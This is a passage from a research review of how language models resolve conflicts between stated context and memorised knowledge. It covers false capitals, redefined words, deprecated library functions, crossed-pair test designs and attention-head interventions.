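Hungary's susceptibility is the average persuasion score, 0.054, about a seventh of the invented country's. In this example the true context has the higher persuasion score, although neither context changes the most likely answer. The scores measure how far the probabilities move, not whether they move towards the answer in the context.

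Du and colleagues calculated both scores for Pythia models on 122 relations, such as a country's official language, with 50 real and 50 invented entities for each. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 relations with open questions and for 61 with yes–no questions. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no significant difference, perhaps because it had stored too little about the real entities.

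Persuasion scores only partly predict which answer the model gives. Contexts whose answer the model repeated had significantly higher scores than the others in only 59% of relations for open questions and 34% for yes–no questions. The researchers calculated the scores from next-token probabilities alone, so the scores may not reflect a difference between two answers that begin with the same token.

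### Whether familiar facts resist more

If each appearance of a fact in training strengthens the stored association, context should change a model's answers less when the fact is familiar. Several results fit this idea. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, Du and colleagues found that susceptibility to context fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, although the correlation was weak (−0.23). Susceptibility ranged from low to high among rare pairs but was seldom high among very common ones.

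Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, found a much larger contrast between two kinds of fact. Llama 3 8B accepted a plainly stated false capital in 0.5% of prompts but a false Olympic champion in 77%. Some of this gap may reflect missing knowledge, because the study counted any answer the model gave on its own as its memory, even if the answer was wrong.

Other results are less consistent. Fouilhé and colleagues found a clear effect of the country's frequency in 17 of their 31 models, but none in Qwen3-32B, the largest. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may store facts about even rare countries firmly. Alternatively, their public word counts may not match Qwen3's training text. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, popularity mattered little for four of the five models when the false sentence stood alone, but became important for most of them once the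 conversation included the model's earlier answer.

Studies also disagree about which facts models are most likely to keep when the context contradicts them. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's tendency to change or attract dispute predicted resistance better than its popularity did. Surprisingly, models were harder to persuade about the changeable facts. Jeripity Venkata found instead that popularity predicted resistance, and that the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry did not improve the prediction. But that study used mostly stable facts, and an edit to the entry may not concern the fact being tested.

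The familiarity of the false answer may also matter, but two studies found opposite effects. Longpre and colleagues found that T5 followed the passage more often when the substituted person was more popular, at least on questions close to its training data. An earlier study of capitals, which Fouilhé and colleagues set out to reproduce, found that a more frequent false city made the memorised answer more likely. The two studies used different models and kinds of question, so either result might be specific to its setting.

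### When the passage should lose

A model should sometimes follow a passage that contradicts a fact it has memorised. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football World Cup. A model trained before the 2026 final has stored Argentina as the world champion, and if the prompt reports that Spain won, the model should use the prompt. But a model that always followed its prompt would repeat any falsehood that someone inserted there.

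Sun and colleagues varied the task to see how models handle passages that contradict a memorised fact. They first identified an answer that each model consistently preferred. They then wrote passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly, and used these passages in tasks that required different sources of information.

When the models only had to copy out the relevant sentence, contradictions made little difference. When they had to answer from the passage alone, all six did worse if the passage contradicted what they had stored. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. When the model had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible contradiction. So under both instructions, GPT-5.2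 sometimes answered from the source it was supposed to ignore.

The models Jeripity Venkata tested switched between sources more reliably than those in Sun and colleagues' study. When told to use only the document, all five followed it every time in a sample of 100 questions. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini followed the document only 6–12% of the time, but the two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, followed it 51% and 71% of the time. Differences in task difficulty may explain the contrast with Sun and colleagues' results. Jeripity Venkata used one-sentence documents and short answers, while Sun and colleagues used longer passages and asked the model to write an explanation and then choose among four options. In their own-knowledge task, one of those options was the memorised answer, so it appeared in the prompt regardless of what was in the passage.

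The follow rate is also a limited measure of binding. Gemini's answers followed 97.6% of false sentences by default and 11.8% when the prompt told it to use its own knowledge. Changing the instruction presumably did not remove its ability to link the film to the false director, so a memorised answer does not prove that the model failed to form the binding. Testing whether it did requires measurements inside the model, for instance of the attention heads that carry each answer.

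Stored facts can interfere even when a model is grading another model's answer. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommends treating a toothache with sandpaper and motor oil. One model, relying on the passage, answered that home treatment is possible, which matched the reference answer. GPT-4o, as the grader, marked the model's answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, agreement was 0.79 between GPT-4o and human graders and 0.90 between the humans, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Studies that use a language model to score conflict experiments risk the same bias.

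### Deprecated functions

Programmers meet this problem in practice because software libraries change after a model's training ends. Bae and colleagues asked Llama 3 models to solve Python exercises, picked a function the model had used, and repeated the exercise, this time stating that Python had removed the function. The 1B model still used the function in 95% of its answers, the 3B model in 84% and the 8B model in 83%.

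Here, larger models followed the prompt slightly more often than smaller ones, but with capitals they followed it far less often. When the prompt plainly stated a false capital, the 1B model repeated it 48% of the time, the 3B model 8% and the 8B model 0.5%. One plausible reason for the difference is that the tasks require different skills. A model can follow a false statement about a capital just by copying a city, but avoiding a familiar function means finding another way to write the program. Ignoring the prompt about the functions was also arguably reasonable, since they still existed.

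Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested 11 older models on 270 real changes to Python libraries. They selected these models because their training data predates December 2023. When given only a short description of a change, the models at least partly adopted it in 75% of their programs, and 43% of those programs ran. With full documentation, the figures rose to 93% and 66%. Asking the models to reason first and then check their own code raised the share that ran by another 11 percentage points.

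Some of the failures have causes other than memory. Even with the best prompts, 195 programs did not adopt the change, but only 16.4% of these used the old version alone. A larger share, 42.1%, left out what the update required. When programs adopted the change but crashed, the cause was often wrong parameters or invented behaviour, which could reflect weak programming as much as memory of the old version. Of the 270 changes, 97 introduced new functions, which had no old version to remember.

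### One candidate is enough for copying

The prompt "Paris is in Italy. Which country is Paris in?" contains only one country, so a model can answer "Italy" by repeating it, without linking it to Paris. The answer shows that the prompt overrode the stored association with France, but not that the model formed a binding. Most of the prompts in these studies have the same problem, because each offers only one new answer of the right type.

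Fouilhé and colleagues found evidence that some models do little more than copy. They changed the false statement to a denial, such as "The capital of Poland is not London", and compared the probabilities of London and Warsaw. In the smallest Pythia model they tested, with 160 million parameters, the denial had little effect on how often London was more probable than Warsaw. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it reduced that share by 42 percentage points. The small model apparently responded more to the presence of "London" than to the meaning of the sentence.

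Real passages sometimes contain a second candidate answer by accident. In one of Longpre and colleagues' examples, the question is how many farmers the US has. After the substitution, the passage mentions "1000 sq metres farmers" and 757,900 agricultural workers, and the model answers 757,900. The researchers also sampled 40 "other" answers from a model that can only pick out words from the passage. In 65% of them, the model had picked an unrelated part of the passage. Some of the substitutions made no sense, which may have pushed the model towards other words. Still, a test using passages with only one candidate would miss these errors.

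### Crossed pairs

A test of binding against memory needs at least two entities whose attributes have traded places:

Paris is in Italy. Rome is in France. Which country is Paris in?

Both countries are now in the prompt, and the memorised answer is one of them.

| What decides the answer | "Paris is in Italy." | "Paris is in Italy. Rome is in France." |
|---|---|---|
| The binding in the prompt | Italy | Italy |
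| The stored association | France | France |
| Any country in the prompt | Italy | Italy or France, 50% each |
| The country in the prompt if there is only one, otherwise the stored association | Italy | France |

The model in the last row follows every false statement in the single-candidate test and none in the crossed test, so even a perfect score on the first test doesn't predict the score on the second. The crossed prompt still needs controls for position, because "Italy" is also the country nearest to "Paris" in the prompt.

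Two pairs leave one ambiguity. "France" may come from the weights, but a model that mixes up the pairs in the prompt, or guesses, gives the same answer. Rotating three pairs separates these:

Paris is in Italy. Rome is in Spain. Madrid is in France.

When the question is about Paris, "Italy" follows the binding, "France" follows the stored association, and "Spain" follows neither. Suppose that across many such prompts a model follows the binding 60% of the time, the stored association 30% and neither 10%. If its guesses are spread evenly across the three countries, each country receives 10% from guessing. The binding then accounts for 50% of the answers, the stored association for 20% and guessing for 30%. A model may also answer "France" because it is correcting the text, so the question should specify the source, for instance by asking where Paris is according to the text.

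None of the datasets behind the results above fully meets this condition. Longpre and colleagues removed every mention of the original answer from the passage, so it could not belong to another entity there. Jeripity Venkata's conversations contain both answers, as do the pairs of contradictory passages that Sun and colleagues used in one task, but in each case the answers concern the same entity. The model has to choose between two claims about one film rather than work out which director belongs to which film.

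Fouilhé and colleagues came closer to a crossed design with a filler text that assigns wrong capitals to a series of other countries. A model that copied capitals from this prompt indiscriminately would often pick the wrong one. However, they left the true capital of the country being asked about out of the filler, so a model that gave the true capital could not have taken it from another pair in the prompt. For stereotypes, the prompt "The nurse is male. The CEO is female." is already crossed, because it gives each job the gender stereotypically associated with the other.

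*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic texts with many competing candidates, but no memorised answer contradicts the text. The researchers took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten versions of every article with invented people, places, dates and numbers. In the earlier comparison's terms, the original articles are agreeing pairs and the invented ones are arbitrary pairs.

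All nine models tested did significantly worse on reasoning questions when the answer depended on invented details. Scores fell by 7.0 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B and 8.1 for OLMo-3-7B-Think. The drops were about as large on questions whose answer the text states outright, at 7.0 and 9.3 points. Familiar content therefore helps even when the model only has to find a detail in the text.

Tighidet and colleagues also found that models that failed on an invented article rarely gave the answer from the original one. They conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of the errors. But an article about an invented space programme contains little that would trigger recall of Apollo, so this result doesn't show what would happen with familiar names. The drop might also come from the invented names themselves, if models track unfamiliar names less well. Exchanging the real names within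 each article would keep them familiar but make the stored associations wrong, which would turn the articles into a crossed test.

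## Experiments that give a familiar word a new meaning

A prompt can give "doctor" a different meaning for the length of a passage, even though the word's link to "hospital" is not a fact that a prompt can contradict. Contracts, technical manuals and the rules of games often redefine ordinary words in this way. In the experiments on facts, a model that gives the memorised answer may be correcting a false statement. Definitions avoid this ambiguity, because a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest" makes no false statement for the model to correct.

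### A Stroop test for words

In the Stroop task, a classic psychology experiment, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears. They are slower when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, even if they answer correctly. The "doctor" prompt from Wang belongs to a similar test for language models, which can detect the old meaning's influence even when the answer is right. Each item has a familiar word ("doctor"), a target that the prompt gives as its new meaning ("forest"), and a distractor that goes with the old meaning ("hospital"). The score is

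S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital).

The logarithms are natural, so each additional unit multiplies the odds of "forest" over "hospital" by about 2.7. Interference is the difference between the scores with neutral words, such as "class", and the score with "doctor":

Δ = average S with neutral words − S with "doctor".

For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the score averaged 16.64 over six neutral words and was 8.03 with "doctor", so the interference was 8.61. The familiar word cut the odds by a factor of about 5,500.

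This item is an extreme case. Wang tested 176 items, each in four wordings, on 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Average interference ranged from 1.31 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, where the familiar word divided the odds by about 4, to 2.71 in Qwen2.5-7B, where it divided them by about 15. Every model's average was positive, but about a fifth of the individual comparisons showed no interference or the opposite effect. Interference was strongest when the prompt presented the definition as the rule of a game (3.15) and weakest when the definition came from a technical document (1.75).

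The kind of redefinition mattered more. The last column of the table shows how much interference increases with each one-unit increase in the model's preference for the distractor, measured with no definition in the prompt.

| Kind of redefinition | Example | Distractor | Interference | Odds divided by | Increase per unit of prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "small" means "big" | tiny | 1.16 | 3 | 0.03 (not significant) |
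| Arbitrary | "doctor" means "forest" | hospital | 3.97 | 53 | 0.20 |
| Ambiguous word | "jaguar" means "car" | animal | 2.66 | 14 | 0.15 |
| Technical term | "thread" means "process" | sewing | 2.54 | 13 | 0.19 |

Arbitrary redefinitions may produce the most interference because they are the only ones in which the new meaning has no stored link to the word. Training has already linked "jaguar" with cars and "small" with "big", so in those items the weights support both the target and the distractor. The questions for antonym items also called for a synonym of the word, while the others called for a related word, which could account for part of the difference.

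Across all items, each additional unit of prior preference for the distractor predicted 0.114 more interference, after Wang controlled for word frequency, wording, model size and other factors. If one model prefers "hospital" to "forest" by ten units more than another does, its expected interference is therefore about 1.1 higher. For antonyms, the relation was too weak to distinguish from zero. Larger models and instruction-tuned ones, which have had extra training to follow requests, showed somewhat less interference.

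These results show that the old association still affects the probabilities, but not that it weakens the binding between "doctor" and "forest". Only one of the prompts contains the word "doctor", and its presence alone may make "hospital" more likely. A further control could define "class" as "forest" in a passage that also mentions a doctor. If "hospital" gained as much probability there, the interference would come from the presence of "doctor" and not from a weaker link to its new meaning.

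### Restoring the margin

Wang tested which activations could undo the interference by patching five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The experiment used only antonym items on which the model had shown interference, 32 for most models and 14 for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. A typical prompt is a statement that "small" means "big", followed by a request for a synonym of "small". The neutral version has a word such as "item" in place of "small". Wang copied activations from the neutral run into the other run at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the defined word where it recurs in the request.

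Copying all three restored nearly the whole margin between "big" and "tiny", with average recoveries of 0.92 to 1.06 (1 is complete). The best pair was always the two occurrences of "small", which gave 0.59 to 0.89 in the same layer. Patching only one of them could make recovery strongly negative. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was about −2.4 for either occurrence alone and 0.89 for both. This is probably because after a single patch the word in the question no longer matches the word in the definition, so the definition doesn't apply.

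High recovery from the two occurrences of "small" is expected, because these words differ between the prompts, and patching them in the early layers is almost the same as retyping them. The contribution from "big" is more informative because the word is identical in both prompts, so its activation can differ only through the words before it. Adding "big" to the patch raised recovery by 0.11 to 0.36, which suggests that its activation carries some information about the word it defines.

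Wang then took the activation for the new meaning from a different item, such as "cold" in a prompt that defines "hot" as "cold", and left the other two patches unchanged. Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and its average was below zero in every model. The reason becomes clear from the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. These are the average changes in Gemma-2-2B:

| Source of the activation at the new meaning | Logit of the new meaning | Logit of the old associate | Margin |
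|---|---|---|---|
| Same item | +0.2 | −3.7 | +3.9 |
| Another item | −8.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 |

Both patches lowered the score of the old associate, and the failed one lowered it more. But the failed patch lowered the score of the new meaning even further. The same happened in the other models, although in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct the successful patch also lowered the score of the new meaning by 7 points, compared with 11 for the old associate. An intervention that makes "tiny" less likely therefore does not necessarily make the definition more effective.

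The failure of the other item's activation is weaker evidence about binding than it seems, because an activation from "cold" carries the wrong word as well as the wrong link. It would probably reduce the score of "big" even if it carried no link at all. Wang notes that separating these two effects requires an activation for "big" from a prompt that defines a different word as "big". The patching also can't explain why stronger priors cause more interference, because it used the one kind of item for which Wang did not find that relation.

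### Definitions that models ignore

Interference from a stored meaning can be strong enough to change a model's answer. A task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tests on which larger models did worse, told models to redefine π as 462 and asked for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the options. The smallest model in every series did better than chance, but the largest scored at or below chance in more than half of the series.

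The best current models have largely overcome this problem. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested newer models on 1,244 of these redefinition questions. GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63.0% of the time. Without the redefinition, both GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so the definition overrode a meaning they had stored. Even a score of 99.8% doesn't measure how much probability the model gave the old answer.

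Earlier models had more trouble with harder questions. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on redefinitions of 15 constants and 16 units of measurement. An answer counted as anchored if it would have been correct without the redefinition. When the prompt assigned an absurd number to a constant and asked a simple question about it, such as its first digit, the 405-billion-parameter Llama model never gave an anchored answer. When the prompt instead replaced one constant with another, such as π with Planck's constant, and the question required several steps, 53% of the model's answers were anchored, compared with 33% for the 70-billion version and 20% for the 8-billion version.

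Larger models can correctly answer more of the original questions, so they have more original answers to repeat. This probably explains part of the difference between the 8-billion-parameter model and the others, but the two largest had answered similar shares of the original questions correctly (80% for the 70-billion model and 73% for the 405-billion one). One of the hard questions also asked for the surface area of the Earth, which a model can recall without using π, so an anchored answer to it doesn't prove that the model failed to register the new value. Multiple-choice questions raised the largest model's rate of anchored answers to 93%, perhaps because they put the original answer in the prompt.

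Formal logic offers a cleaner test, since a definition there determines exactly one answer. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, gave three models the rule that AB means A + B and asked them to simplify AB + A′B. In this notation, + means "or" and A′ means "not A". Under the rule, the expression becomes

(A + B) + (A′ + B) = 1,

because either A or not-A must be true. Under the usual convention, AB means "A and B", and the expression simplifies to B. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B. Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the new rule here, but in another question it used the standard behaviour of a logic gate that the prompt had redefined.

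Each of the three models answered five or six of the seven questions with redefinitions correctly (71.4% or 85.7%), so a single question changes a score by 14 points. Redefinitions weren't the single hardest of the five kinds of question for any model, although Thota and colleagues conclude that they were the hardest for all three. One model did worse on ambiguous hardware questions, and the other two scored the same on redefinitions as on questions with missing information.

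### When the definition is missing or disguised

A stored meaning has even more influence when the model doesn't see the part of the document that contains the definition. One contract in Wu and Xiao's study defines "Trademarks" as only the names in an attached list, and requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Without the definition, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly applied this requirement to a similar name that was not on the list. It answered correctly once it had the definition.

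Wu and Xiao also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The terms were common words with new meanings, made-up words, or ordinary words in their usual sense. Without the definitions, GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of questions wrong for the redefined words, 12.7% for the made-up words and 4.2% for the ordinary ones. The made-up words serve roughly as controls, because the model has to guess their meaning but has no familiar one to mislead it. The comparison is imperfect because the three groups had different questions and a language model wrote the answer key.

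DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the same ordering. On a larger set of these questions, supplying the original definitions raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%. Asking the model to write its own definitions first raised accuracy only to 71%, as one would expect if those definitions came from the same stored meanings that caused the errors.

In program code, the body of a function determines what its name means. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 short Python programs and made two altered versions of each. One changed a name or comment, for example from "even" to "odd", and the other changed the code so that it no longer matched the words. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had to predict the output. Their accuracy fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points, and many of their wrong answers matched the misleading words.

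Part of this drop comes from how the programs were selected, because the researchers kept only those that misled at least one of the models. A model that follows a misleading comment isn't always relying on its weights, because the comment is part of the prompt. A misleading function name is closer to a redefined word, since only the name's ordinary meaning suggests the wrong result. Patching showed that the effect of the change started at the altered word or code in the early layers, moved to a few other tokens in the middle layers, such as the "0" in a test for even numbers, and then reached the final position.

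### Later text can undo a definition

A model may also follow a definition at first but abandon it because of a later sentence. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 870 redefinitions made from 30 words. In their example, the model is instructed to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then complete "The cat chased the tiny gray...". Across all redefinitions, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59% and reduced that of the ordinary completion ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

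The researchers then put one sentence between the instruction and the incomplete sentence. "The letter eats crumbs", which uses "letter" in the new sense, changed almost nothing. "The mouse eats crumbs", which uses "mouse" normally, made "mouse" the preferred completion again. Without an instruction, the inserted sentences had little effect, so repeating a word can't by itself explain the reversal. A model's failure to use a definition can therefore depend on the rest of the prompt as well as on the strength of the old association.

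The completions may not measure how the model interprets "letter". An instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" doesn't require the model to write "letter" when referring to a mouse. One alternative wording told the model to change only its interpretation of the words, not its use of them, and the inserted sentences had broadly the same effects. The instruction also made the words it mentioned more probable in sentences where the new meaning was irrelevant, so some of the change may come from repetition.

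### Variable names as priors

Examples give evidence about a word's meaning but don't fix it as a definition does. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how models weigh such evidence against the stored meaning of a name in *Variable names provide priors*. In one task, a prompt lists the width, depth and deflection (the amount of bending) of several beams. Depth affects deflection far more than width does, but every beam in the examples is as deep as it is wide, so the model can't tell from the numbers which column matters more. It then has to use the column names and its stored knowledge of beams to predict the deflection of beams with unequal width and depth.

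The researchers scored each prediction against the prediction for the same beam with its two measurements exchanged:

T = log(ratio of the model's two predictions) / log(ratio given by the formula).

A beam 200 units wide and 100 deep bends four times as much as one 100 wide and 200 deep. If the model's predictions also differ by a factor of four, T is 1. If they differ by a factor of two, T is log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. T is 0 if the predictions are equal and −1 if they differ by a factor of four in the wrong direction.

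On 25 tasks with five models, the median score was between 0.61 and 0.98 for each type of formula when the columns had their usual names. Swapping the names made the median negative, and neutral labels gave 0. Both names were present whether or not they were swapped, so the models must have linked each name to its own column. The result depends on both the prompt, which shows which column is the depth, and the weights, which supply the effect of depth.

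Ma and colleagues then replaced some of the five examples with ones in which the two columns' effects were swapped. The scores below are medians across the five models on 12 of the tasks.

| Contradicting examples | With neutral labels | With meaningful names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.89 |
| All five | −0.86 | −0.24 |

Five contradicting examples were enough to reverse the predictions in both cases, but much less strongly when the names suggested the original relation. The prior weight expresses the remaining influence of the names:

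prior weight = (T with names − T with neutral labels) / (1 − T with neutral labels).

The weight on the names is 0 if they make no difference and 1 if the model ignores the examples. With five contradicting examples, it is (−0.24 + 0.86) / (1 + 0.86), or 0.33. Averaged over one to five contradicting examples, the weight was 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash. In longer prompts with 20 examples, it fell towards zero as more of the examples contradicted the names.

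The decline resembles Bayesian updating, the standard rule for combining a prior belief with evidence. In the simple version that the researchers fitted, the names give the original relation some initial log odds, a, and each contradicting example subtracts the same amount, b:

log odds after k contradicting examples = a − bk.

With invented values of a = 3 and b = 1, the odds start at about 20 to 1 in favour of the relation the names suggest. They are even after three contradicting examples and about 7 to 1 against that relation after five. With neutral labels, a is 0, so five examples make the odds about 150 to 1 against it. When the researchers fitted the rule to prompts with up to five contradicting examples, it predicted the prior weights for 8 to 20 examples well in four models, but DeepSeek-V3.2 departed from it. These results describe the models' answers and do not establish that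 the models do this calculation internally.

Gradual change is reasonable when the evidence is a set of examples, since some might be errors or exceptions. A glossary entry, however, settles what the word means in that passage. Wang suggests that a model that treats a definition as uncertain evidence would show the kind of interference found with "doctor" and "hospital".

### More than one definition

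Each of Wang's prompts contains a single definition, so a model can answer "forest" just by repeating it, as it can when a prompt states a single false capital. The beam task requires the model to distinguish two names, but the stored meaning of each name helps once the model has linked the name to the right column.

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) tests models with a prompt that swaps two Python functions. Normally, "len" gives the length of a value and "print" displays a value. After the swap, a program that displays the length of x must contain len(print(x)) instead of the usual print(len(x)). The models preferred the usual form. As with two crossed pairs of cities and countries, they may have relied on the old meanings or mixed up the new ones.

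Wang's neutral control could help separate these explanations. Suppose a prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and "sailor" as "hospital", then asks about "doctor". The answer "hospital" could come from the stored association or from confusing the two definitions. A matched prompt would define "class" as "forest", keep the definition of "sailor", and ask about "class". The model would then answer "hospital" mainly by confusing the definitions, so any higher rate with "doctor" would measure the effect of the stored association. The control would not show whether that association supplied "hospital" directly or made the model more likely to retrieve the wrong definition.

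## Interventions that show which parts of the model carry each source

If stated and memorised answers reach the output through different parts of a model, changing one of those parts should shift the model from one answer to the other. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 tested this by changing attention heads, and all three shifted a large share of the answers. Later work has confirmed many of these effects, but not the idea that each head serves only one source.

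### Memory heads and context heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used 62,992 prompts that state a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then ask for that country's capital. For each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B, they calculated how much the head's output raised the score of the memorised city (Warsaw) relative to the stated one (London). They then picked a "memory head", which favoured the memorised city, and multiplied the vectors it copies by −0.7. This raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86% and cut the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. Fouilhé and colleagues later repeated the prompt design on more models.

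A multiplier of 0 would have switched the head off. A negative multiplier reverses its output, so a head that normally raises the score of Warsaw lowers it instead. The experiment therefore shows that this head can block the memorised answer, but not that the answer normally depends on it. The head also seems specific to geography. The words its weights promote most strongly are largely geographical, and on a dataset of facts from several fields, the same change reduced both kinds of answer and produced more invalid ones.

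In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Without the false statement, the models completed all of these sentences correctly. With it, GPT-2 gave the true answer 4% of the time and Pythia-6.9B 30%. The researchers then multiplied the attention from the final position to "Google" by five in two of GPT-2's attention heads and three of Pythia's. True answers rose to about 50% in both models.

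These heads lower the score of the word they attend to, so the model outputs "Google" less often when they attend to it more. In GPT-2 they did not raise the score of "Apple", which outscored "Google" mainly because the score of "Google" had dropped.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, removed heads altogether. To find which answer a head supported, they ran the model on a second prompt with a placeholder instead of the false capital stated in the prompt, copied that head's activation into the original run, and held the other heads fixed. Across eight models, removing heads that supported the stated capital raised the share of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7% on average, and removing heads that supported the memorised capital raised the share of stated answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

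Heads found using facts about capitals also affected answers about other facts, so Jin and colleagues call them universal. But the size of the effect varied. In GPT-2 XL, removing heads raised the share of memorised answers from 59% to 98% for capitals but only from 42% to 53% for continents. In LLaMA2-7B, the share for continents rose from 31% to 91%.

Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL prompts that stated both the true capital and a false one. The model output the true one 97.6% of the time. By blocking attention to different words, they found that the model was copying the true capital from the prompt and no longer retrieving it from the country's name.

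### Facts or copies

The heads that lower the score of "Google" apparently suppress copying from the prompt in general, not only the copying of false statements. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced most of Ortu and colleagues' results and then replaced the false statements with true ones, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should do little harm on these prompts. But when the researchers multiplied the attention by ten, correct answers fell below 70% in both models, and Pythia often continued with "the" or "also".

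The rise in true answers also depended partly on the prompts. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the true answer was part of the subject's name, as in "Apple A5". With the attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts. On the other prompts, 23% of its answers were the true one and 45% were neither the true one nor the stated one. So when the intervention stopped GPT-2 from copying "Google", it could often copy "Apple" from the subject instead, without recalling a fact. Pythia depended less on such names. Its share of true answers rose from about 30% to about 40% on prompts without the answer in the subject.

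Even before any intervention, sentence form affected how often GPT-2 gave the true answer. When the false statement and the incomplete sentence both had the usual form, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 412 of the 10,000 prompts. Changing only the false statement, to "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google.", raised the number to 2,186. When both had the new form, the number was 45. GPT-2 therefore seems to follow the prompt partly by repeating the earlier sentence, which requires no binding.

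Campregher and colleagues also found that a head's effect depends on the kind of answer. In Pythia-6.9B, one head supports the stated answer when the answer is a location but the true answer when it is a language. Its average effect over the whole dataset is close to zero, so a search for heads with large average effects would miss it. These differences were larger in Pythia than in GPT-2, possibly because of model size, though the two models also differ in design and training. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) also reproduced the original results on GPT-2 and Pythia, but found that heads in Llama 3.1 8B were much less specialised.

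### Heads that switch roles

A different prompt can reverse a head's effect even when the kind of fact stays the same. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested Gemma-2B on capitals, using either a single false sentence or a persuasive paragraph that supported the false capital. Fouilhé and colleagues later built their prompts from this dataset, ParaConflict.

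When the prompt contained the single sentence, Li and colleagues identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the stated capital, by 0.11 to 0.18. When the prompt contained the paragraph, removing two of these heads lowered that probability, by 0.13 and 0.17. Removing whole attention layers also had inconsistent effects. Only 6 of the 26 layers made the memorised answer more likely when removed in all three conditions (the sentence, the paragraph and no false statement).

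The effects of removing heads also aren't additive. With the paragraph in the prompt, the intact model gave the memorised capital a probability of 0.03. Removing the most effective head raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although removing any one of them alone had also raised it.

Li and colleagues explain both results with a model small enough to analyse by hand. It has two layers with one head each, and it can both recall facts and continue repeated sequences. The head in the first layer marks each word with the word before it. The head in the second layer does two jobs. It attends to the subject of a fact and outputs the stored attribute, and it also uses the marks to find the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, which it copies. When a prompt calls for both, the model gives the memorised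 answer if

exp(a_fact) × w_fact > exp(a_copy) × w_copy.

Here a_fact and a_copy set how strongly the second head attends to the subject and to the word it could copy, and w_fact and w_copy set how strongly it then promotes each answer. With invented values of a_fact = 2, a_copy = 3 and w_fact = w_copy = 1, the two sides are about 7 and 20, so the model copies.

In this situation both heads support copying. Removing the first head alone destroys the marks, so the second head has only the fact to retrieve. Removing the second head as well deletes the memorised answer. A researcher who tests the heads one at a time might remove both, because each head's role depends on what the rest of the model is doing, and two changes that help separately can cancel out when combined.

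The example also shows why being able to control which source determines the answer is not evidence that the model stores the two separately. Changing a_copy from 3 to 1 would switch the answer from the copied word to the fact, even though the same head supplies both. Li and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce such a head in a simplified setting. Their proof doesn't establish that large models contain this exact arrangement, but it fits the way the heads in Gemma changed roles.

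Control can be effective even when heads have overlapping roles. Li and colleagues' method records the outputs of selected heads in one run of the model, then adds scaled copies of them in a second run, so that earlier changes can't distort what it adds. When Gemma was given misleading paragraphs, this method raised its rate of true answers from 0.2% to 73.4%, averaged over six kinds of fact. Jin and colleagues' method reached 42.4%.

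### A direction that shifts the balance

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for where a model chooses between the answer in the context and the one stored in its weights, rather than for the heads that supply those answers. A typical prompt states that the capital of France is London, tells the model either to ignore the context or to listen only to it, and asks for the capital. After extra training on this task, versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2 solved it with 85–95% accuracy. The prompts in each pair differ only in the instruction, so patching activations from one into the other can show which layers carry the choice.

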